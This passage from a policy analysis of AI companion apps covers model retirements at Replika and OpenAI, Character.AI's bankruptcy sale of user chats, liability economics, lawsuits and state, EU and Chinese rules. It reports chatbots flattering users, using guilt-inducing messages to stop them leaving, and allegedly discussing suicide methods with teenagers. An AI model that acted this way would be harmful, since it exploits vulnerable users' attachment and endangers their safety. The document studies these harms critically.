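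Finally, a review covers only the version of the product that was tested. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, so an audit every two years would almost certainly have missed it. A report should therefore name the version it covers and expire when the firm makes a major change to the model, the persona prompts or the memory. Between full reviews, the reviewer can keep test accounts open and rerun the automated tests on each new version before release. At Character.AI's average computing cost in 2025, generating the replies for 30,000 conversations of 20 messages each would cost about $200. The simulated users and the AI judge would cost more, but the tests would still be cheap enough to repeat before every major release.

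## Changing, selling or closing a companion that people are attached to

A firm may choose to change or withdraw its companion after a bad review, or may have to because it is short of money. Either can hurt users, because they are attached to a character that the firm can alter overnight. If the firm replaces the model but keeps the persona prompt and the stored memories, the companion can still name the user's sister but may sound like someone else. The user can't keep the old version, because the companion runs on the firm's servers.

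### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika had sold erotic role-play as part of its paid version. In early February 2023 it stopped its companions from taking part, and companions that had been affectionate for months began changing the subject when users flirted. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile adults. Users reacted so strongly to the change in their companions that moderators of Replika's forum on Reddit posted links to suicide helplines.

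In late March Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, restored the earlier version for people who had signed up before February 1. She wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". This helped existing users, but the date someone joined has little to do with safety. A 15-year-old who had signed up in January by lying about their age could regain erotic role-play, which was unavailable to a 40-year-old who joined in March.

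De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using surveys, experiments, and forum posts from before and after the removal. Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. Users also rated themselves closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The link between seeing a companion as changed and grieving for it may partly reflect wording, since someone who writes "he's gone" expresses both at once. But the link suggests that a firm can remove a feature with less harm if the character otherwise stays recognisable.

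Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 records from Replika's forum. In December 2020, an update erased much of what companions had learned about their users. The number of posts tripled in the following weeks, and they describe the reaction as grief rather than inconvenience. Their data end on January 1, 2021, so they don't cover reactions to the 2023 change.

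They also report that half of the records contain intimate language, such as "I love" or "best friend". Much of that figure comes from how they chose the records, because they searched about 158,000 posts and comments for keywords that included intimate language. Only 976 records, about 12% of those that mention a fault in the app, also contain intimate language. Because the software matched parts of words, it could also count "heartbroken" as a report of something broken. The account of December 2020 is better evidence of attachment than the percentages, but readers can't judge the grief for themselves because the researchers quote no posts, to protect users' anonymity.

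Forum posts show that some Replika users grieved and what they missed, but they can't show what share of users grieved, how long the grief lasted, or how many were relieved by the change and kept quiet. People choose whether to post, and one distressed member can post 50 times. The forum has 79,000 members, equal to about 4% of the estimated 2 million people who use Replika each month. A firm could measure these reactions by surveying a random sample of users before a change, a month after it and again after six months.

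### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar episode with GPT-4o, which had become notorious for flattery. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested that they had lost a friend or a way of working, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. He called the sudden removal a mistake and said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

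On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day. This gave most users 15 days' notice, though some business customers could keep the model in their custom chatbots until April 3. Developers who had built products on the ChatGPT version of the model got about three months' notice. Thousands of people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and some wrote about it as if a partner were about to die.

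OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day and its newer models offered the warmth people had missed. It did not cite safety, though it faced several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions. The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 450,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if 1 user in 20 paid, about 2% of subscribers still chose it on a given day.

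The revenue from those subscribers shows why a firm might keep a risky model. At $20 a month, 450,000 people pay $108 million a year. Only some of them would cancel, and OpenAI could afford to lose them all, but a small firm that gets most of its revenue from its most attached users could not afford to lose those users. OpenAI may have had good reasons to bring the model back only for subscribers, such as the cost of running an old model, but free users who missed it then had to pay to relieve a loss that the company had caused.

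Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the August protest. Some users were attached to GPT-4o as a companion and others depended on it for work, but having no choice about the change helped unite them in a common campaign. These users had also chosen to post, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how much harm the change did.

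### When to change at once

Both episodes leave a firm with a difficult decision when its companion is unsafe, because giving notice keeps the unsafe version in use for longer. Suppose removing a model overnight would seriously harm 12 users, and three months' notice would reduce that to 4. These numbers are invented:

| Users the old model harms each month | Harmed if removed overnight | Harmed with three months' notice |
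|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 + 4 = 19 |

Giving notice is better if the old model harms two users a month, and worse if it harms five. Nobody has measured either kind of harm well enough to fill in this table for a real product, but a firm can still roughly sort its changes by urgency. It should immediately stop a companion from encouraging suicide or having sexual conversations with children, and explain the change to users afterwards. It can phase in a less flattering tone over several weeks, as long as the crisis protocol protects users of the old version. Someone outside the team responsible for revenue should decide whether to keep the old version for longer.

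### The sale of Character.AI

A firm that runs out of money may lose control over what happens to its companion. Character.AI, whose computing cost more than its users brought in, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and looked for a buyer under court supervision. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that billing would continue unchanged and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It would wind down the platform if no suitable bid came. A user who had talked to the same character for two years therefore had a few weeks to decide whether to delete the conversations or trust an unknown buyer with them.

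Many Character.AI users had reason to think their chats would not be sold without their permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a court filing by the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. When users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered "Not without your explicit permission". But the privacy policy, which the company had revised on July 1 while already looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal data if the company was sold.

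The date matters because American bankruptcy law applies the privacy policy in force on the day a firm files. If that policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, the firm can't sell the data in breach of it until an ombudsman has advised the court and the court has approved the sale. A firm that expects to fail can therefore rewrite its policy before filing. It isn't clear that Character.AI did this. The Justice Department's office wanted the company to put the earlier versions of its policy on record and show how it had told users about the changes.

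The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By November 18, Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review any sale of users' data, Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

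The states had set nine conditions for a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract for bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. Its contract would move users' chats without further consent and end the privacy promises when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

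Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on November 23 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The buyer could have resold the data and ignored requests to delete it. The contract required it to hire only Character.AI's top lawyer, not the safety staff. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

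The same bidder won the auction on December 1, but had to raise its offer to over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, but not to users' chats. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, adults' accounts, characters and chat histories move to the buyer so that people can carry on as before, but the accounts and data of users under 18 do not. Shannon has not yet ruled on the sale and will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8. The company hopes to complete the sale around December 31.

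Leaving out minors' data is an improvement on what the states had objected to, and it evidently didn't deter bidders, since the winning offer was more than three times the opening one. But the company can leave out data only from users it knows are minors, and a child who gave a false birthdate counts as an adult. The company did not explain in its announcement what happens to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 16, or whether it will delete the minors' data it keeps.

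The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built its core assets from data it had no legal right to use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether it did. In October, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warned that Character.AI had voluntarily adopted limits such as its ban on open-ended chat for minors, and that a buyer could reverse them.

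A court order to delete every chat would protect users' privacy but destroy their companions' memories of them. Asking for consent solves most of this conflict, because active users can answer the next time they log in. Smalley reports 12 million monthly users worldwide, so even if all of them were American, about 9 million of the 21 million American accounts would be idle. The owners of those accounts gain nothing from the transfer, and the company could delete their chats without taking a companion away from anyone.

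### Preparing users for a change

Vidler and Middleweek want firms to consult users, give notice and offer support when they change features that relationships depend on. For a planned change, 90 days' notice is a reasonable starting point. The firm, not the character, should give the notice, because a companion that announces its own end will make users feel they have to save it.

During those 90 days, users should be able to try the new version and switch back. The firm can also show long-standing users replies from both versions and ask whether each sounds like their companion. If many don't recognise the new version, the firm should adjust its tone before the switch.

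Some people will need more help, so the crisis team can identify users with recent warning signs, move them last and check on them afterwards. For a few weeks, the app should treat everybody as it treats users after a crisis, with a more sensitive detector and no sales prompts. If the firm keeps the old version available, it should not charge extra for it. If it removes a feature that people paid for, it should refund the rest of their subscription.

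Users also need a copy of their history, including the companion's summary of them and the prompt that defines its character. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023, for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. An exported file makes that easier, though a different model won't write in quite the same way. The app should ask for the password again before an export, because a violent partner could use the file to read the user's whole history.

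The table shows the estimated cost of all this for a firm with one million monthly users, 100,000 of whom subscribe. The computing cost is based on the 50 cents per user per month that Character.AI spent in 2025, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

| Step | Rough cost | Why a failing firm skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions for 90 days, adding a fifth to computing | $300,000 | It wants to drop the dearer version |
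| Export tool, two engineers for two months | $70,000 | The tool helps users move to a rival |
| Twice the usual crisis review for 90 days | $125,000 | It is cutting staff |
| Refunds of $35 to 5% of subscribers | $175,000 | It needs the cash |
| Three months of service before closure, with ten staff | $2 million | Creditors want the money |
| Deleting chats instead of selling them | Up to $1.2 million in lost sale price | They may be among its last valuable assets |

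The last figure is the $24.7 million in cash divided by 21 million American accounts, assuming one account per user. It is an upper limit, because the buyer also gets the brand, the app and the models. For a healthy firm, the first four steps cost a total of 67 cents per user, which is affordable for a change made once a year or less.

### Money and data rules for closure

A closing firm has little reason to treat users well, since it no longer needs them to come back. In bankruptcy, its managers must try to get as much as possible for creditors, and users are creditors only for what they have paid in advance. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so keeping the service running unchanged for three months would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the cash in the winning bid.

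A firm can make closing cheaper by accepting no new users and limiting the rest to, say, 20 messages a day, which also helps people get used to having less of the companion. At Character.AI's average 2025 cost of about a thirtieth of a cent per message, computing for 12 million users under that limit would cost at most $2.4 million a month. But someone still has to pay for it, and the firm may have no money left by then.

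The firm therefore has to set the money aside while it is financially healthy, in a trust that creditors can't normally reach. American coal companies similarly have to post a bond for restoring the land before they start mining. For the firm in the table, saving $2 million over two years would cost $1 per user a year. That is under a tenth of what Replika earns per user, but two-thirds of what Character.AI earned per user in mid-2025.

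Closures can also come suddenly. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was shutting down because an expected investment had fallen through. It later released software that let owners run the robot without the company's servers. A companion firm could prepare a similar release for adults in advance, though users would no longer have the firm's crisis protocol.

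The firm should put its data rules in the privacy policy, because a bankruptcy court will look at what it promised users. The policy could allow chats to go only to a buyer that continues the same service under the same policy, and only for users who agree. Requiring consent protects users better than letting them opt out. After the genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers asked it to delete their data, but probably not all of the others had thought about it and consented. The firm should delete minors' chats, idle accounts and all records of users' crises before any sale. The policy should also state that any change applies only to later conversations unless the user agrees, so that the firm can't rewrite the rules for existing chats just before a sale.

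Finally, somebody has to decide when closure begins. Managers still hoping for another investor will put off telling users, because an announcement could frighten the investor away. The trust's terms could require the firm to notify users once it has less than three months' cash left, and let the trustee release the money for the final months without the managers' consent.

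## How law and liability change what is profitable

A firm that sets aside money for its own closure, pays crisis reviewers and lets users leave without pressuring them to stay has higher costs than a rival that does none of this. Suppose two companion firms, A and B, compete for the same users, and each can be careful or careless. The table shows invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's listed first.

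| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6 and 6 | 2 and 9 |
| A is careless | 9 and 2 | 4 and 4 |

A earns more by being careless whatever B does: 9 rather than 6 if B is careful, and 4 rather than 2 if B is careless. The same is true for B, so both are careless and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms earn less because, when both make users feel guilty for leaving, neither wins the other's customers and some people give up on companions altogether.

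An agreement between the two firms would probably not last, because each would gain by breaking it. A $4 million penalty for carelessness would make being careful more profitable, whatever the other firm did. If its rival was careful, a firm would earn $6 million by being careful and $5 million by being careless. If its rival was careless, it would earn $2 million by being careful and nothing by being careless. Both would therefore choose to be careful, and neither would pay the penalty. But if the authorities catch only 1 careless firm in 10, the penalty has to be $40 million to have the same effect, which is more than Character.AI earned in a year.

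Large firms behave as if they recognise that having to be careful puts them at a disadvantage when their rivals don't. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that when Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in August, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to lawsuits in October by asking for industry-wide policies. Both requests are self-interested, but that doesn't make a common rule a bad idea.

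The real payoffs may be different. If two careless firms earned 7 each, both would prefer to stay careless and would lobby against the rule. The only argument for the rule would then be the harm to users, which the table leaves out.

### The Hand formula

Lawsuits can also make carelessness expensive. American courts often explain negligence with a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner should have taken a precaution if

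B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Take human review of crisis cases at a firm with one million weekly users. With a second model to screen out false alarms, review would cost roughly $500,000 a year on the assumptions used earlier. If a court values a death at $10 million, the firm should pay for review if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 5 percentage points a year:

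5% × $10 million = $500,000

Preventing one death every 20 years would be enough. On the same assumptions, over 1,200 at-risk users reach a reviewer every week, so a jury might easily believe that review would prevent one death in 20 years. The firm could reply that nobody has shown that review prevents any deaths. Better evidence on crisis protocols would therefore make negligence easier to judge, whichever side it helped.

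The formula gives the wrong answer if a firm counts lost revenue as part of the burden. In the earlier example, a manager could count the $2.5 million earned by the guilt-inducing message as the cost of removing it, and conclude that the message should stay unless each of the ten injuries does more than $250,000 of harm. But most of that money comes from users who would otherwise have left. If the firm removes the message, it loses their fees but they keep the money, so society loses far less than $2.5 million. The burden should include the cost of building a safeguard and any real benefit users lose, but not the revenue from manipulation.

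### Firms that cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm only if it has enough assets to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, which it could prevent for $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the Hand formula requires the precaution. But the firm can't lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It saves money by skipping the precaution and going bankrupt if the harm occurs. Shavell adds that such a firm has less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would be paying to cover losses that otherwise fall on its victims.

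Character.AI's bankruptcy may leave little money for victims. If the judge approves, the auction will raise about $45 million in cash and licence fees, an eighth of the jury's penalty against Meta in New Mexico. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid before people with injury claims. In August 2024, two months before the first family sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, buy out its investors and rehire its founders. Investors and founders therefore received far more than the sale will raise for creditors.

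This means that large penalties do little to deter small companion firms, many of which have few assets and run at a loss. It doesn't prove that a lack of money made Character.AI careless, because managers who expect their firm to succeed also expect it to be able to pay damages.

Lawmakers have three main ways to deal with companies that could avoid paying for the harm they cause. They can require insurance, which gives insurers a reason to inspect the product and charge careless firms more. They can set rules that apply before anyone is hurt, or they can make others, such as a parent company, pay. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, would have made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. That might apply to a parent company that keeps its companion app in a subsidiary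 with almost no assets, but not to an investor who simply sold shares early.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on AI companions so far came in a case Megan Garcia filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to Character.AI characters, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app drew him into a sexual and emotional relationship, that he told the character about his suicidal thoughts, and that just before he died it asked him to come home to it.

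Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app could count as a product under product liability law for claims about its design, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She let the claims against Google proceed too, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that the company helped to build the technology.

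The ruling on product liability could be costly for the industry. In an ordinary negligence case, the family has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. In some states, the maker of a defectively designed product may have to pay even if its staff were careful. A design claim also focuses on features the firm chose, which are easier to examine than one of the millions of sentences a chatbot produces.

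But Conway was deciding only whether Garcia had a case to argue, so she had to assume the alleged facts were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. The terms are undisclosed, so the settlement is a poor guide to how much other firms should spend on prevention.

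### Raine v. OpenAI and the other private suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending a conversation or alerting anyone. If that is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the danger, and doing more for that one user would have cost very little.

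OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer, it argued that Adam broke its terms of use, which required a parent's permission and forbade getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' numbers could be right, since a product can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do serious harm in its other messages.

Causation is the hardest part of such a case. Many people who die by suicide were already ill or in distress, and courts have traditionally hesitated to blame someone else for a suicide. Under New York's bill, as introduced, courts would have presumed that a chatbot contributed to self-harm it had encouraged, unless the firm showed otherwise. That presumption is reasonable because the firm holds the logs, while the family may have only what is on a phone.

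Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots and that over 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June. The defence fits a companion badly because the firm's own model writes the replies. It might still help a character platform defend against some claims about personas that users wrote.

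*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more private injury suits and a proposed class action over children's data in mid-October. Many of the earlier California cases have been combined into a single coordinated proceeding, and the lawyers expect the four new injury suits to join it.

No court seems to have held a chatbot firm liable for a user's death or injury yet. The best-known cases against Character.AI ended in settlements, and those against OpenAI are unresolved. A firm therefore has to estimate its legal risk from allegations, one early ruling in a family's favour and some secret settlements, without any damages award.

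### The states' suits and Meta's settlement

State attorneys general have sued on different grounds that avoid much of the difficulty with causation. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. To win on that charge, a state mainly has to prove that the claims were misleading, whereas a family has to prove why someone died. Kentucky's earlier complaint against Character.AI also relies partly on consumer law.

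The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI told Levy that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. No court has ruled on these allegations. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's court. Florida filed a similar case in June, so nine courts may rule differently on the same product. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would make it harder for an executive to assume that only the company will pay damages.

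The model for these cases is the settlement that Meta accepted in August, while on trial over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on teenagers. Levy puts its value at $18 billion and Lecher at up to $17 billion. Meta also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and to stop notifications during school hours. The payment is roughly a month's revenue for Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, so the changes to the product may matter more than the money. Because the settlement concerned social media, it is weak evidence of whether a court would find an AI companion harmful, but it shows that states acting together can get a very large firm to redesign its product.

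### California's rules

California passed the first of its companion chatbot laws, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025. It defines companion chatbots broadly but exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Firms must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may not run a companion without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refer users to crisis services, and they must publish the details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

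Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $1,000 minimum lets people sue without putting a price on their distress, and lets lawyers combine many small claims. If a firm with $30 million in annual revenue injured 30,000 users once each, the minimum damages would equal that year's revenue.

Adam's Law, or SB 1119, is much stricter for minors. According to the text on GovBuddy, a firm must either find out a user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. The age normally comes from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store. From July 2027, the default settings limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and almost no memory between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

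The law also requires firms to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from doing 14 things to a child. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Most of the tactics in the farewell audit would break one of these rules. If a child is in imminent danger, the firm can choose between alerting a linked parent and offering a direct connection to a crisis line. If the firm learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

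State and local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue for actual harm, though emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. These penalties far exceed the revenue a companion firm earns from a child. If Character.AI's 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors are distributed across states in proportion to population, about 250,000 are in California. At $1.50 a year each, those accounts would bring in under $400,000 a year, while one negligent violation that affected all of them could cost $1.25 billion.

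Most firms will therefore find it cheaper to exclude minors. A firm that admits only adults avoids nearly all of the duties, as long as it checks ages and publishes how it does so. Its main legal risk is then that the age check is inadequate.

The law may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It repeals the parts of SB 243 that protect users a firm knows are minors, including the requirement to remind them every three hours to take a break. Nothing in the text delays the repeal, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, but the new protections don't begin until July 1. Firms should keep the old reminders running until then.

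Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, California's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred firms from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with them, among other things. Newsom feared that this would amount to a ban. He had a point, because no firm can prove that a language model is incapable of a given behavior. Adam's Law instead requires reasonable measures, a standard that firms can meet but that leaves more to argue about in court.

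Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed Adam's Law in committee, according to the California Legislature. OpenAI supported it. Both houses passed it, by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT already had similar rules, so the law will cost OpenAI less than it costs rivals that have been less careful.

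California also imposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, Lecher reports. A firm that planned to put its companion in a doll or a robot for children will have to sell it elsewhere or wait.

### New York's rules

New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues. The three-hour notice will rarely appear, since the average Character.AI user reportedly spent 80 minutes a day on the app. Nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, so the crisis protocol is much more useful than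 the notices.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, because the law gives users no right to sue, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. The penalty under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* is up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That would be 18% of revenue for a firm with $30 million in annual revenue, but Meta takes in $5.5 million in about 15 minutes. Because the fine does not depend on the number of users, it is a serious threat to a small firm but almost meaningless to a large one.

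Governor Hochul signed a second law on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on January 1. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a dozen features that firms may not offer to anyone under 18. A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person or has emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with them. It also may not flatter them, produce sexual material or encourage secrecy. Here too, a firm's practical choice is to exclude minors or sell them a different product.

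New York's attorney general can seek damages, closure of the chatbot, destruction of data and a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Closure is the most powerful of these remedies because it works even against a firm that has no money. The original bill applied the $25,000 penalty to each violation and also let injured users sue, but reports on the signed law mention only suits by the attorney general. Families may therefore have to rely on one office with many other priorities.

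Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told Levy that this was the country's strongest law on AI safety for children. His group helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, so he is not a neutral judge. The law is probably the strongest on what a chatbot may say to a child, but California's goes further on time limits, memory and private lawsuits.

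Both states' companion laws give adults little beyond a notice and a crisis protocol, and no specific protection against a character that pleads with them to stay. General consumer law might cover such pleading if a court found it deceptive or unfair.

### Federal, European and Chinese rules

The United States has no federal law on AI companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, test their companions for harm and enforce age limits. The order did not cover the makers of Replika and Chai. Responding takes only staff time and legal fees, but the commission can use what it learns to bring cases against unfair or deceptive practices. It can also seek over $50,000 for each violation of the children's online privacy rules.

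The largest publicly known penalty on a specialised companion firm in Europe came from a privacy regulator. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, two years after blocking the app. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, explained its practices poorly and had no effective age check. The fine was about a fifth of Replika's estimated yearly revenue. European privacy law would have allowed a fine of up to €20 million, which might have closed the firm. The decision was about data handling, so a firm could comply with it fully and still design its product to make users dependent.

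The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. National authorities can fine a firm up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 7% would be about $14 billion. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with $30 million in revenue would pay at most about $2.1 million.

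Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the Act is poorly suited to companion AI. It is hard to apply to harm that develops over months within a relationship, often without anyone intending it. Many users also have no recognised vulnerability when they sign up but become vulnerable through the conversations. A curiosity hook, for example, deceives the user but takes only a minute and a half of their time, which no regulator would call significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could bring a case about a thousand hooks, but it would need the firm's logs and experiments to prove it.

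Teo and colleagues also find that neither American nor European law makes clear enough who is responsible when a companion AI hurts someone. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, should help a little. They treat software as a product, cover medically recognised damage to mental health, and do not require the injured person to prove that the maker was careless.

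China has proposed the most direct rules on design. A draft that its Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025 would bar providers of human-like AI from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, an easy exit that the companion may not obstruct, and a human to take over when a user talks of suicide. Services with over a million registered users would need a safety assessment. If a firm refused to comply, regulators could order it to suspend its service, and it would lose all its Chinese revenue. The ban on these design goals would apply directly to Chai's effort to make sessions less likely to end. But rules that require a firm to monitor its users' emotions and dependence are more worrying in a country where the state has wide access to private data.

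The next table compares the penalties for a firm with $30 million in yearly revenue, roughly what Replika and Character.AI each earned in 2025.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injured users | At least $1,000 per violation, so 30,000 violations equal a year's revenue |
| California SB 1119 | Prosecutors, and families for actual harm | $5,000 per child if negligent, so 6,000 children equal a year's revenue |
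| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | $15,000 a day, or 18% of revenue over a year |
| New York, 2026 law | Attorney general | Up to $25,000, and possible closure |
| EU privacy law | National data authorities | Up to €20 million, most of a year's revenue |
| EU AI Act | National authorities | At most 7% of revenue |
| China's proposed rules | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service in China |

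Whether a penalty deters a firm depends on how much the firm gains from the breach and how likely it is to be caught. The guilt-inducing message added $25 per subscriber, so a $5,000 penalty per child outweighs the gain if the authorities catch more than 1 case in 200. With 100,000 subscribers, the same message would bring in $2.5 million, while the fine under the EU AI Act would be at most $2.1 million. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore keep the message even if it were certain to be fined once. A regulator can prevent that by ordering the firm to remove the message and checking that it does.

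### Free speech

The strongest legal challenge to these rules will probably rest on the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. If conversations with a companion are a form of fiction, as Voinea and colleagues argue, firms could claim similar protection. Conway's early ruling in the Garcia case leaves that question open.

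States can most easily defend rules about how the product works, such as time limits, notifications, memory and crisis referrals. Bans on what a character may say are harder to defend. New York's law, for example, may prohibit a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old which ending of a novel it prefers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Official examples and a test with a maximum failure rate would help. Until those exist, careful firms will block more than they need to, and careless ones will risk breaking the law.

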